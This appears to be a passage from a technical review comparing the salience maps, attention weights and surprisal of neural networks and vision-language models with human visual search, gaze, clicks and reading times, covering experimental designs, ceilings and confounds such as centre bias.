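Suppose people search slowly at 5 degrees, faster at 15, and equally fast at 30 and 60. Measure A fits this pattern because it rises and then levels off. Measure B fails because it barely responds to a bar that nobody would miss. Measure C would make a good detector because it always finds the target, but it gives a barely visible tilt the same score as an obvious one, which counts against it as a measure of how much things stand out to people. A ratio below 1 at large angles would be worse, because the measure would rank an ordinary bar above the odd one.

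A rising ratio could also mean that the measure gives higher values to tilted bars regardless of their surroundings. Two extra sets of displays can rule this out. In one, all 49 bars have the same tilt, and the ratio for the bar in the target's position should fall to about 1. In the other, a single upright bar stands among tilted ones. The ratio should still be above 1 if the measure reflects contrast, but would be below 1 if it reflects tilt. To match the human asymmetry, the ratio should also be lower than for a tilted bar among upright ones.

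The researcher can also vary the number of bars, since adding more should make little difference to a target that pops out. However, the ratio tends to fall as distractors are added, even if the target's own score stays the same, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few. If the distractors' scores vary randomly, the highest is on average about 0.8 standard deviations above their mean with 3 distractors and about 2.8 with 255. Reporting the index as well helps to separate this artefact from a real effect of crowding.

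A classifier trained on photographs has no class for tilted bars, so the choice of output for a gradient map is somewhat arbitrary. Prompting a vision-language model with "Is there a tilted bar?" provides a relevant output, but the measure may then reflect the question as much as the bar's contrast with its surroundings. Activation magnitude avoids this problem because it can be computed without choosing an output.

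A failure may also come from the network rather than the measure. To check this, one can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to locate the tilted bar from the network's activations. If the probe fails at a layer where it can locate a red bar among black ones, the network may have lost the information about tilt before that layer. If the probe succeeds but the ratio stays at 1, the measure fails to detect information that is present.

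### Gaze-prediction models on odd-one-out displays

Kotseruba and colleagues ran a large test of this kind on 20 saliency models. Twelve were classical algorithms that compute salience from the image by a fixed rule, and eight were deep networks trained to predict gaze. None measured what influences a classifier or a language model, so the results do not validate or refute internal measures such as gradients and attention weights. They do show that success at predicting gaze on photographs does not guarantee success on simple displays.

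The test used 2,514 artificial displays on a 7 by 7 grid, in which one item differed in colour, orientation or size. To imitate eye movements, a program visited the highest point on each saliency map, suppressed it and moved to the next highest. Within 100 visits, three classical algorithms found over 90 per cent of the targets, and one deep network came close. Within 25 visits, most models missed more than half. Checking 25 of the 49 items at random would find the target 51 per cent of the time, so many models did little better than chance. The human data came from different images, 51 similar patterns from another collection, on which gaze reached 98 per cent of the targets after an average of 13 fixations.

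The models also differed from people in how they responded to larger differences. Two classical algorithms, like measure C above, found colour targets almost perfectly even at the smallest differences in hue. The global saliency index was almost ten times lower for orientation than for colour, and only one of the best classical algorithms scored consistently above zero for orientation. Two of the deep networks gave lower scores to larger targets in the size displays, nearly the opposite of what people do.

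Kotseruba and colleagues also collected 2,001 photographs of natural odd-one-out scenes, such as one unusual object among many similar ones. SAM-ResNet had the best average ratio of the networks, at 1.40, but scored only 1.04 when the target did not differ in colour. It came second to last on the artificial displays, possibly because its learned centre bias helps with photographs but not when targets appear anywhere on a grid.

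Adding odd-one-out photographs to the training data made little difference. One network went from finding 68 per cent of the artificial targets to 72 per cent, and another stayed at 46 per cent. This suggests that a shortage of such pictures was not the whole explanation, but two networks and a modest number of extra pictures are too few to show that training cannot solve the problem.

Li (2020), in *A Psychophysiologically Oriented Saliency Map Prediction Model*, reports a similar result on SID4VAM, a collection of 230 artificial images. Spectral models, which analyse the repeating patterns in an image, outperformed deep networks trained to predict gaze. A grid of identical items is a repeating pattern, so these displays may particularly suit spectral models. The human data are also limited because, as Kotseruba and colleagues point out, the people who viewed SID4VAM had a task, whereas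 gaze models usually aim to predict viewing without one.

### Visual search in vision-language models

In tests from 2025 and 2026, researchers showed vision-language models the same kinds of display, mostly asking the models questions about what the displays contained. In *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025) asked three models released in 2024 which quarter of an image contained a target, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. They also tested 90 people, showing them each image only briefly so that they could compare human accuracy directly with the models'.

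When the target digit differed from the others in colour, GPT-4o was right 85 per cent of the time, regardless of the number of distractors. When the digits were all one colour, or when only the combination of colour and shape identified the target, its accuracy fell as distractors increased. The effect of size was graded. GPT-4o found a much larger circle 83 per cent of the time however many distractors there were, but it found a slightly larger circle only 43 per cent of the time on average, and less often as distractors increased. People showed a similar pattern. The other two models were less human-like. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost some accuracy with more distractors at every target size, and Llama 3.2 90B hardly distinguished between the sizes.

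Dahou, Huynh and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious*. Their benchmark, SalBench, uses images with an element that is unusual in colour, intensity or orientation, and GPT-4o scored only 47.6 per cent. This does not necessarily contradict Burden and colleagues, because finding which quarter of an image contains a specified target is a different task from working out what is odd about a picture. A model may fail the second task when forming its answer.

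Wick tested newer models and found that accuracy on the easy displays was no longer informative, because every model found a red T among black Ts without error. For conjunction displays with 32 items, GPT-4o performed at chance, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were right 98 per cent of the time. Wick therefore counted the reasoning tokens each model produced before answering, as a substitute for search time. GPT-5.5 used about the same number however many black Ts there were, but about 5 more for each extra item in conjunction displays when the target was present. Across 16 combinations of display and answer, its token counts had a rank correlation of 0.91 with human search times.

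The resemblance is weaker in the details. In conjunction searches, GPT-5.5 used more tokens per item when the target was present (4.98) than when it was absent (2.94), the reverse of the human pattern. But in a search for a T among Ls of the same colour, it used 3.8 tokens per item when the target was present and 12.5 when it was absent, which matches the human order, so the reversal is not a general feature of the model. Claude Opus 4.8 produced almost no reasoning tokens on most displays, so its flat token counts do not measure how difficult the search was for it.

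Wick also tested the asymmetry between tilted and vertical bars, using only a 45-degree tilt. Both models were least accurate at confirming that an all-vertical display contained no tilted bar. Claude Opus 4.8 was right on 51 of 100 such displays, compared with 96 of 100 when it had to confirm that an all-tilted display contained no vertical bar. People should find the all-vertical case easy, because a tilted bar would pop out. The comparison is confounded because one question used the word "tilted" and the other "vertical". These displays also contained no odd bar, so the errors do not show how strongly one stands out to the models. The test described above needs displays with a target at several angles.

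In *Human-Like Attention?*, the largest human comparison, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) showed the same displays to 1,250 people and three small Google models. The task was to say whether a plain yellow square or cube was present among 4 to 256 items. Across 18 conditions, the error rates of people and models had a rank correlation of 0.82. Much of this correlation could come from the six conditions in which the target was the only item of its colour. If those six were the easiest for both groups and the other twelve were ordered at random, the expected correlation would still be 0.67.

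Zhang and colleagues added blue circles to a display of yellow circles and blue squares while keeping the total number of items the same. This made the search easier for people but harder for the models. People could probably ignore everything blue, and replacing some yellow circles with blue ones left fewer yellow items to check (43 instead of 65 in a display of 128). The models also tended to give the same answer to every difficult display. With 256 items and textured yellow shapes as distractors, they missed about half of the targets but almost never reported a target that was absent. Such errors may come from a bias toward one answer, so they are poor evidence about salience.

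All of these comparisons concern the models' answers. A model can answer correctly while its attention weights or gradients highlight the wrong item, or the reverse. Burden and colleagues came closest to an internal test when they trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.2 90B. The probes could solve colour searches from earlier layers than conjunction searches, which fits the idea that colour differences are simpler to represent. But a probe shows only that the information is present at a layer, not that the target has a higher salience score than its neighbours. Someone could run the tilted-bar test on an open model like Llama, whose activations and gradients are available, and compare the ratios with human search times.

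### Salience and meaning inside image networks

Meaning and contrast overlap in photographs, so it is hard to tell which of them a network responds to. To separate the two, Opielka, Loke and Scholte (2024) made a set of images in which they varied salience and meaning systematically, described in *Saliency Suppressed, Semantics Surfaced*. They then looked for each kind of information in ResNets, which are convolutional networks, and in vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches.

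Their approach examines how a network represents whole images instead of scoring individual pixels. Such methods generally compare the activation patterns that different images produce. If images with similar salience produce similar patterns at some layer, even when their meanings differ, that layer carries information about salience. The same comparison can show whether a layer carries information about meaning, using images that have related meanings but differ in salience.

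Among networks trained to classify objects, ResNets were more sensitive to salience than vision transformers. The networks suppressed salience information in their early layers, and ResNets did so more strongly when trained with CLIP, a method that uses pictures paired with text. CLIP training also strengthened the representation of meaning in both types of network. Opielka and colleagues conclude that representing meaning is a key factor in aligning networks with human visual perception, and that suppressing salience is unlike what the brain does.

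Given these results, a ratio near 1 in the tilted-bar test may accurately describe a network that has suppressed information about contrast by the layer tested. Testing every layer would show whether the tilted bar stands out early and then fades. The results of Opielka and colleagues are also compatible with the successful probes in Llama, because a probe can pick up a weak signal that contributes little to the overall pattern of activations. Neither experiment shows which attribution method would give the tilted bar the highest score.

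### From bars to words and concepts

Researchers sometimes say that an unexpected word pops out of a sentence, or that a concept stands out from others inside a language model. For now, this is an analogy with vision. The experiments on bars, colours and shapes do not show that people detect an odd concept equally fast however many other concepts are present, or that a language model contains anything like the suppression between similar neurons in V1.

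A grid of bars is visible all at once, while readers take in a text gradually. The difference in orientation between two bars can be measured in degrees, but there is no agreed scale for how much "justice" differs from "tax" in a paragraph about gardening. A word printed in red would probably pop out because of its colour, but a language model that receives only the text would have no information about that colour.

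Researchers can still apply the design of these experiments to text. They could place one sentence about a different topic in a passage, make that topic more distant from the passage's own in several steps, and check whether its salience score rises. Moving the same sentence into a passage about its own topic would separate the effect of contrast from the strength of the concept itself. There are no established human results for such passages, so people would have to judge them first, and the researchers would have to accept whatever pattern the judgements showed, even if there was no pop-out.

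## Comparing salience measures with people on images

Photographs seldom contain one item that everyone agrees should score highest, like a tilted bar in a grid of upright ones, so researchers compare a network's salience map with maps built from human clicks, ratings or gaze. They report correlations from about 0 to above 0.7, and much of that variation comes from the choice of measure rather than the choice of network.

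### Six human tasks on 25 photographs

Langlois, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity*, made the broadest early comparison. They took 25 photographs from the collection of Koehler and colleagues, along with the eye movements from its three viewing tasks. They then collected responses to the same photographs in three new tasks:

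- **Patch ratings.** People rated 144 circular patches of each picture, as for a meaning map, but with a thumbnail of the whole picture beside them.
- **Change detection.** People saw a red dot on the picture for a second and, after a blank second, judged whether it had moved by a few pixels. They detect such shifts better in some parts of a picture than in others.
- **Spatial memory.** People placed a dot where they remembered seeing it, and the next person had to remember that new position. After 20 rounds, the dots had gathered around landmarks in the picture.

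The three gaze maps correlated with one another at 0.72 to 0.86, but the spatial memory map correlated with them at only 0.14 to 0.17. Unreliable data cannot fully explain these low correlations, because the split-half reliability of the tasks ranged from 0.63 to 0.92.

Langlois and colleagues combined the six maps into a weighted average that captured as much of their common variation as possible. This average accounted for 53.3 per cent of the variance. It correlated with five of the maps at 0.73 to 0.81 and with the spatial memory map at 0.42.

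Langlois and colleagues then computed salience maps for trained image classifiers, including AlexNet (a convolutional network from 2012), several later convolutional networks and a vision transformer. The best match to the shared component was AlexNet with smoothed guided backpropagation, which combines SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation. Its average correlation with the shared component was 0.71, compared with 0.36 to 0.65 for the individual human tasks. They had chosen the amount of blur on the same 25 pictures, but this hardly inflated the result. The correlation was still 0.71 when they chose the blur on 12 pictures and tested it on the other 13.

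They conclude that the best network maps capture something in the pictures that guides people regardless of the task. The higher correlation with the shared component is weaker evidence for this than it seems. If two noise-free human maps correlate with each other at 0.5, and a network map correlates with each of them at 0.5, then the network map correlates with their average at 0.58, because averaging dilutes what is specific to each task. The result is still evidence against the network map following only one of the tasks.

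The main limitation, which Langlois and colleagues acknowledge, is that they used only 25 pictures. Each picture needed more than a hundred participants, so a larger set would have been expensive. They also computed their error bars by resampling the human responses, so the bars don't include uncertainty about how the results would differ with other pictures.

### The same networks under different measures

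The type of salience measure explained 35.9 per cent of the variance in agreement with people, the network's architecture 25.3 per cent, and the images it was trained on 1.5 per cent. These shares depend on which measures and networks the researchers included. On average, maps based on guided backpropagation correlated with the shared component at 0.51, attention modules built into the networks at 0.38, and class activation maps, such as Grad-CAM, at 0.27. A researcher who had computed only class activation maps would therefore have judged these classifiers less human-like than one who had computed only guided backpropagation.

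Built-in attention matched people less well than maps computed after the fact, even when the underlying networks were similar. The *Appendix to "Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity"* reports that the weights of an attention module built into a version of the ResNet-110 classifier correlated with the shared component at 0.31, while smoothed guided backpropagation on an ordinary ResNet-110 reached 0.68. For a different module added to a VGG network, the corresponding figures were 0.53 and 0.64. The gap is surprising because developers often designed such modules to imitate human attention.

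However, guided backpropagation tends to reproduce the photograph even in an untrained network, which may explain some of the winning measure's success. Langlois and colleagues tested only trained networks, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the 0.71 came from training. These correlations also do not correct for centre bias. Two programs that compute salience from the image alone, without a trained classifier, predicted the human maps about as well as the best network maps.

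Class activation maps can score low against human maps even if they represent the network accurately. They are coarse, whereas some of the human maps contain fine detail. They also highlight evidence for one class, and nobody asked the participants about that class.

### Swapping masks between people and networks

Langlois and colleagues went beyond correlations by testing whether the regions highlighted in a network's salience map help people recognise a picture. They converted each photograph to greyscale and multiplied it by a salience map, leaving about half of its area visible. People saw the result for 200 milliseconds and chose the best description from a list. In the control condition, the mask was a randomly rotated salience map from another photograph.

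People recognised pictures better with the correct mask for all three measures tested on AlexNet. The benefit was largest for smoothed guided backpropagation and smaller for Grad-CAM and another class activation method. This order matched how well the measures had correlated with the human maps.

The control may have been too easy to beat. The researchers used a wrong mask only if its correlation with the correct mask was below 0.4. Correct masks often reveal the centre of the picture, so this rule would have excluded many wrong masks that also reveal the centre. A blob at the centre of every picture would have been a harder control.

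The reverse experiment masked pictures with the human maps and gave them to the networks. For each network, Langlois and colleagues took the class it ranked first for the original picture and found that class's rank r for the masked picture. With N classes in total, the score was:

recognition = N / (r + N)

If a network has 1,000 classes and its original answer falls to 50th place, the score is 0.95. Scores were higher with the correct mask than with another picture's mask for every type of human map. The advantage was larger for patch ratings than for gaze, again matching the correlations. But the difference was statistically significant for only five individual pictures, including those of a lighthouse, a boat and a dog.

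The first experiment shows that the highlighted regions contain information people can use, but the classifier might not depend on those regions. The second shows that classifiers keep more of their original answer when the regions people select are visible. Together, the experiments are better evidence than the correlations that people and classifiers rely on some of the same regions, although a map that covered the main object would pass both tests.

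### Attention weights in four captioning models

To find out which part of a model makes its attention human-like, Christian and colleagues trained four captioning models on the same data, one for each combination of two encoders and two decoders. The encoder, which extracts features from the picture, was either a convolutional network (CNN) or a vision transformer (ViT). The decoder, which writes the caption, was either a transformer or an LSTM, an older type of network that carries a running memory from one word to the next.

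The researchers compared the models' attention weights with the gaze of the 49 students in the social and description tasks. The table gives the average rank correlation with individual students. "Cells covered" is the number of cells, out of 196, that an equally spread-out map would cover if it weighted them equally. The last column is the correlation between the maps for the two tasks.

| Map | Social | Description | Cells covered | Similarity between tasks |
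|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and LSTM | 0.243 | 0.222 | 195 | 0.745 |
| ViT and LSTM | 0.223 | 0.206 | 195 | 0.767 |
| CNN and transformer | 0.203 | 0.152 | 91 to 118 | 0.344 |
| ViT and transformer | 0.157 | 0.118 | 121 to 148 | 0.349 |
| People | 0.272 | 0.248 | 18 to 26 | 0.658 |

The type of decoder accounted for 43 per cent of the variance in average agreement, and the type of encoder for 9 per cent. The best model scored 0.243, which is 89 per cent of the agreement between two people. Treating differences between people as noise raises the ceiling to the square root of the agreement between two people, 0.52, and the model reached only about 47 per cent of that.

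The LSTM models matched gaze best even though their attention was spread almost evenly over the picture. This can happen because a rank correlation uses only the order of the cells. It treats two cells that receive 0.52 and 0.50 per cent of the attention the same as two that receive 20 and 1 per cent. A map can therefore rank the cells roughly as people do without concentrating on any of them, which is salience only in a weak sense.

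Christian and colleagues suggest another reason why diffuse maps do well. People have to explore a picture before they know what is worth describing, so their gaze maps include this exploration, while a model processes every cell at once. A map that covers most of the picture may account for more of the exploratory fixations.

The transformer decoders had the opposite strengths. Their maps were sharper and changed more between tasks than people's gaze did. Different students did each task, so one person's gaze may change less between tasks than it appears to in the table. If so, the LSTM maps would be closer to human behaviour and the transformer maps further from it.

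An attention weight describes a different share of the computation in an LSTM decoder than in a transformer decoder, so comparing the decoders also partly compares the measures. An LSTM decoder has one set of attention weights, which determines the mixture of picture features that feeds into each word. A transformer decoder divides this work among 32 heads, and the researchers scored the single head that matched people best. Christian and colleagues also point out that the transformer decoders had more layers and parameters, so size might explain some of the difference in scores.

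The results for brain recordings differed from those for gaze. The researchers used the attention maps to predict the brain responses of eight people who had viewed other photographs. Maps from models with CNN encoders predicted these responses better, while the decoder had no reliable effect overall. The eight people kept their eyes on the centre of each picture and had to say whether they had seen it before, so the brain and gaze comparisons differed in task as well as type of data.

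### Simple baselines and larger models

Christian and colleagues report that their best model, the CNN with an LSTM, beat three standard saliency programs in the social task. In the description task, it beat two of them and did about as well as the third, GBVS. The researchers take these results as evidence that the model captures information missing from programs based on the image alone.

The results are less favourable to the captioning models after correcting for centre bias. In the description task, the four captioning models scored between 0.072 and 0.128, below both spectral residual and the simple map of edges. In the social task, the best captioning model scored slightly higher than spectral residual, at 0.161 against 0.144. The simple maps were optimally blurred, which gave them an advantage, so these comparisons do not settle whether the captioning models' attention is more human-like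 than simple maps of edges or unusual textures.

The LSTM models lost more from the correction because their attention favoured the image centre more strongly. The attention map of the CNN with an LSTM correlated at 0.55 with the average gaze map for other pictures, compared with 0.35 for the CNN with a transformer. After the correction, these two models no longer differed statistically significantly in the description task, but the LSTM models kept a clear advantage in the other three comparisons.

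The researchers also tested two much larger vision-language models, again using the head that best matched human gaze:

| Model | Social | Social, corrected | Description | Description, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best captioning model (CNN and LSTM) | 0.241 | 0.161 | 0.222 | 0.109 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 0.234 | 0.185 | 0.234 | 0.180 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.207 | 0.129 | 0.163 | 0.065 |

Before the correction, Molmo scores about the same as a captioning model with a hundredth of its parameters. After the correction, it has the highest score of any network in both tasks. Qwen3.5 is also large but does much worse, so size alone does not make attention weights human-like. Qwen3.5's maps are also coarser, with an 8 by 8 grid that cannot separate small objects that are close together, compared with Molmo's 28 by 28 grid.

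### Agreement and classification accuracy

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, found that among the most accurate networks, better classifiers selected less human-like regions. They compared 84 classifiers with maps from ClickMe, a game in which a person reveals parts of a picture to help a neural network recognise the object. People mostly revealed parts of objects, such as animals' faces or the blade of a shovel.

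The network measure was the plain input gradient. The best-matching classifier was DenseNet121, whose correlation with human judgements was 38 per cent of the correlation between two halves of the human group. Agreement fell as accuracy rose above DenseNet121's. ConvNeXt had the highest accuracy, 85.8 per cent, but its agreement was only 22 per cent, the same as that of BagNet33, which was 63 per cent accurate.

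These percentages again depend on the ceiling. The two human halves correlated at 0.66, so DenseNet121's raw correlation was about 0.25. The full group's average has a reliability of about 0.80, which gives a ceiling of 0.89 and lowers DenseNet121's score from 38 per cent to 28. Only 42 of the 84 networks did better than a single map, averaged over all the ClickMe pictures, that reflects people's general preference for the centre.

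ClickMe measures importance for recognition rather than salience. Truong, Pesenti and Hasson (2024), in *Explaining Human Comparisons using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps*, instead studied importance for judging how similar two pictures are. They removed feature maps from a network one at a time and recorded how much each removal weakened the network's match with people's similarity judgements. The regions containing the most important features overlapped with those a gaze-prediction program marked as salient, but differed meaningfully in some pictures.

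The decline that Fel and colleagues found might reflect a change in gradients rather than in which parts of a picture the networks use. If newer architectures have more scattered gradients, their maps would match people's less well even if the networks relied on the same parts. Fel and colleagues used no other measure that could rule this out, and Langlois and colleagues had already shown how much the results depend on the measure.

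But Fel and colleagues found a similar trend in another experiment that did not use gradients. They showed 199 people pictures in which between 1 and 100 per cent of the most important pixels were visible, and gave them 550 milliseconds to decide whether each picture contained an animal. The networks classified the same pictures. More accurate networks tended to differ more from people in how quickly their performance improved as more pixels became visible. This makes it unlikely that the trend is only an artefact of the salience measure. Fel and colleagues suggest that the accurate networks may use shortcuts, which are regularities in the training pictures that people do not rely on.

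It is uncertain whether the trend still holds. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats the conclusion but relies on the same three human datasets. Molmo's good results suggest that a modern, capable model can have fairly human-like attention, while Qwen3.5's results suggest the opposite. Neither result tests the trend directly, because Christian and colleagues compared attention weights with gaze rather than gradients with clicks. A proper update would apply several measures to both old and new classifiers and compare the results with the original human maps.

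### Self-supervised transformers

How a network learns can matter as much as its architecture. Classifiers usually learn from pictures that people have labelled, while self-supervised networks learn from unlabelled pictures, for example by giving similar outputs for different crops of the same picture. In *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*, Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025) compared the attention of vision transformers with human gaze. They note that attention tends to be dispersed when transformers learn from labels. According to Christian and colleagues' summary of the results, attention resembled human gaze after self-supervised training, but not after training the same architecture to classify labelled pictures.

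The resemblance varied between attention heads. *Self-trained vision transformers mimic human gaze with surprising precision*, the University of Osaka's summary of the research, divides 144 heads into three groups. One group focuses on the centres of figures, such as faces, another on the outlines of whole figures, and the third on the background. The same network could therefore look very human-like or not human-like at all, depending on which head is chosen.

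An attention head that finds faces can easily match human gaze in pictures of people. In the study by Christian and colleagues, blobs placed on annotated faces matched gaze in the social task about as well as the best captioning model. A comparison on pictures without people would show whether such a head also follows other things that attract human gaze.

### Gaze during a sentence

Most comparisons produce one map per picture, but people's gaze also changes as they listen to someone speak. In a 1999 experiment, Altmann and Kamide showed people scenes with several objects. When people heard "The boy will eat", they tended to look at the cake, the only edible object, before hearing it mentioned. When they heard "The boy will move", they showed no such preference for the cake.

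Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, looked for the same pattern in four CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions. They used a relative of integrated gradients that scores each pair of a word and an image patch by how much it contributes to the match between sentence and picture. For each point in a sentence, they added up the scores of the words so far, set negative totals to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to one. They then calculated:

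target preference = share on the target object − average share on the other objects

Before the sentence named the target, this preference was higher after a verb like "eat" than after a verb like "move" in all four models, by an average of 0.27. Once the sentence named the target, the difference was 0.03 and not statistically significant. A saliency map of the picture alone cannot produce this effect because it is the same for every sentence. A baseline using only the text encoder showed a weak trend that was not statistically significant.

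Shankar and colleagues compared the models with the pattern in the 1999 experiment rather than with its gaze data, so there is no correlation to compare with a human agreement ceiling. The result also rests on 18 scenes. They tried several ways of treating negative scores and chose the one that worked best. They excluded a fifth CLIP model because it gave the target negative scores as soon as the verb appeared, which made its target preference uninterpretable. These choices may be reasonable, but they make it important to repeat the test on other scenes with the settings fixed in advance.

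It is also unclear how far the models anticipate anything. Each model processed the complete sentence before the researchers divided the match among its words. The text encoder's design prevents later words from changing the representation of an earlier word, but a gradient traced back from the whole sentence can still depend on the later words. Running the model on "The boy will eat" alone would be a stricter test. Shankar and colleagues add that the effect could come from a learned association between "eat" and "cake", although they note that the same might be true of people.

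### Training networks towards human maps

Researchers can train a network to make its salience maps more like people's. Fel and colleagues added a penalty to the usual training objective for classifiers. The penalty grows with the difference between the network's gradient map and the ClickMe map, measured at several resolutions. For a vision transformer, agreement on ClickMe rose from 28.7 to 72.6 per cent, and classification accuracy also improved. The network also became more human-like in the experiment with partly visible pictures, although it had not been trained on that task.

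Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, instead trained a vision transformer to match maps of human fixations, changing only the weights that control self-attention. A control model trained on the same maps, but paired with the wrong images. Attention rollout maps from the model trained on correct pairs matched human fixations better than those from the original model and the control on all five scores.

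Knights also tested whether the transformer had acquired three known tendencies of human gaze. The first two rows of the table show the differences in attention density between living and non-living things, and between small and large objects.

| Tendency | People | Original | Control | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for living things | 0.077 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| Preference for small objects | 0.030 | −0.007 | −0.0004 | 0.009 |
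| Spread of attention (bits) | 14.99 | 15.42 | 15.41 | 15.38 |

Training moved all three measures closer to the human results, but most of the gap remained. It closed about 14 per cent of the gap for living things, 43 per cent for small objects and 10 per cent for the spread of attention. For living things, the control produced half the improvement, so some of it came from general features of human maps rather than from what was in each picture. One such feature is centre bias, which remains even when the maps are paired with the wrong pictures.

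Classification accuracy stayed about the same on ordinary pictures, distorted pictures and a separate set of unusual photographs, so a network's attention maps can be made more human-like without making it a worse classifier. Because two networks can be equally accurate while differing in how closely their attention matches people's, agreement with people has to be measured separately from accuracy.

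The same approach failed on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Its correlation with the human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and its accuracy from 80.3 to 68.7 per cent. Knights suggests that transformers are particularly suitable for this approach because their attention weights can change while their learned features stay intact.

The results of Fel and colleagues suggest that the failure may lie in the procedure Knights used rather than in convolutional networks. They trained a ResNet-50 towards human maps and improved both its agreement with those maps and its accuracy. They used gradients and trained the network to classify at the same time, whereas Knights used Grad-CAM at a single stage of a network that was already trained. Whichever explanation is right, agreement with the kind of human data used in training is weaker evidence than agreement with data not used in training, such as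 the responses to partly visible pictures.

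## Comparing salience measures with people on text

Researchers can compare a network's salience scores with the words that readers mark as standing out, or with how long readers look at each word. Marking a word is an explicit judgement, but reading time is only indirect evidence of salience, because people also look longer at words that are long, rare or hard to fit into the sentence.

Eye trackers provide several measures for each word. First fixation duration is how long a reader's first look at the word lasts. Total reading time adds the time spent on every later look, so it is more likely to reflect the word's role in the whole sentence.

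### Attention weights and reading times

In 2021, Hollenstein and Beinborn compared total reading time with attention weights and gradients in models such as BERT. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) describes the gradient results as promising. In 2022, Eberle and colleagues studied the gaze of people reading for a particular task. *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code* (Su and McMillan, 2026) cites that work as evidence that networks do not naturally reproduce highly task-specific gaze.

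Lopez-Cardona and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 24 people as they read pairs of answers to the same prompt and chose the better one. The 360 prompts came from a public collection of conversations with an assistant, and up to three people read each answer. For the models, the researchers averaged attention across the heads in each layer and added up the attention each word received from the rest of the answer. They calculated the rank correlation between these totals and each reading measure.

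BERT and RoBERTa, which use the context on both sides of a word, matched readers better than left-to-right models such as Llama and Mistral. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues suggest that using both sides is closer to how people read. Another possible reason is that early words in a left-to-right model can receive attention from more of the answer than late ones.

Word length may account for some of the agreement. It correlated with total reading time at 0.43, and readers skipped about half of all words. A long word also often consists of several tokens, and the researchers summed the attention to them. Both scores therefore tend to rise with word length, and the researchers did not correct for this. They also chose each model's best-matching layer on the same data, which probably inflated the correlations somewhat.

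Training on human preferences did not reliably make a model's attention more like a reader's. The base version of Llama 3.1 generally matched readers better than versions tuned to follow instructions or to score answers. But three models that score answers matched readers better when they received the prompt along with the answer, as the readers had.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also found stronger correlations for preferred answers than for rejected ones, although some versions of BERT showed the opposite. This finding is hard to interpret because the labels "preferred" and "rejected" came from the original collection, and the participants' own choices agreed with them only 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

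### Surprisal and reading times

Surprisal can be computed without choosing a layer or an attention head. In *Probing for Reading Times*, Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) compared it with the full set of activations at every layer, using eye-tracking data in English, Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish. They fitted a regression to find how to weight the activations to predict reading times.

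The activations' predictive power was concentrated in the early layers. Surprisal predicted total reading time better than the activations did, even though it is a single number per word. The best predictor varied strongly with the language and the reading measure, so a result for English may not hold in other languages.

Like a probe, the regression shows only that the activations contain information related to reading time. It is not itself a salience measure, because its weights are fitted to human data.

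*The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) tests another internal score, which reflects how deep in the network a model settles on a word. As a control, the researchers computed the score in untrained networks, where its relation to reading times changed direction from one eye-tracking dataset to another.

### Attention on words in source code

Su and McMillan trained a network's attention to match programmers' gaze, so their correlations show how well attention can be trained to predict gaze, not how well an existing measure agrees with it. They took a language model of about 350 million parameters, already trained on source code, and trained it further with a penalty for differences between its attention to each word and the share of total gaze time that programmers gave that word. They did not report how well the model's attention matched gaze before this further training.

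The gaze data came from three earlier studies, one with 21 programmers and two with 10 each. The table gives Pearson correlations. The ceiling is the square root of the agreement between people.

| Programmers' task | Between people | Trained model | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing Java code within a project | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Finding memory bugs in C | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Describing single Java functions | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.72 |

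In two of the three studies, the model matched programmers better than they matched one another. Su and McMillan attribute this to the model estimating the group's average. Across the three studies, the model reached 73, 54 and 67 per cent of the ceiling.

The test was also easier than it may appear. The model's input included the words people had looked at, so it only had to rank those words. The researchers held out one programmer at a time, so the training data could include other programmers' gaze on the same code. Holding out whole functions would test whether the model can predict gaze on code it has not seen.

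One Java function in the data calls a method named "compareTo". A version of the model with a simpler penalty gave this name fairly high attention, but programmers hardly looked at it. An earlier study had found that programmers read the inputs to such a call much more than its name. The name still matters a great deal to what the program does, so the simpler model's attention may have reflected importance even though it didn't match where programmers looked.

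### Surprisal and salient entities

*Expect the Unexpected?* (Lin and Zeldes, 2026) studied entities instead of single words. An entity is a person, place, thing or idea that a text refers to, and the same entity may appear as a name, a description or a pronoun. The data contain about 70,000 mentions of 32,000 entities in 255 English documents, from news stories to courtroom transcripts.

Each document has five summaries, and an entity's salience score is the number of summaries that mention it. This score is closer to importance than to contrast, since a summary records what a text is mainly about. The scores reflect human judgement alone in the development and test sets, where people wrote all five summaries. In the training set, a person wrote one summary of each document and language models wrote the other four, so an entity could score 4 without appearing in the human-written summary.

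Lin and Zeldes computed surprisal with a small version of GPT-2. They averaged it over the tokens in each mention and then over all mentions of each entity. Salient entities had higher surprisal than entities that no summary mentioned, but only by about 0.1 standard deviations, which the researchers call "almost negligible". Surprisal also did not rise steadily with the salience score.

They then fitted an equation that accounts for other differences between mentions:

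surprisal = 0.82 − 0.047 × salience − 0.054 × length − 0.849 × nesting + 0.0002 × position

Nesting is 1 if the mention contains another mention, as "the noses of the aardvarks" contains "the aardvarks", and 0 otherwise. With length, nesting and position held constant, each extra point of salience lowers surprisal by 0.047, so an entity that all five summaries mention would have a surprisal about 0.24 lower than one that none mention.

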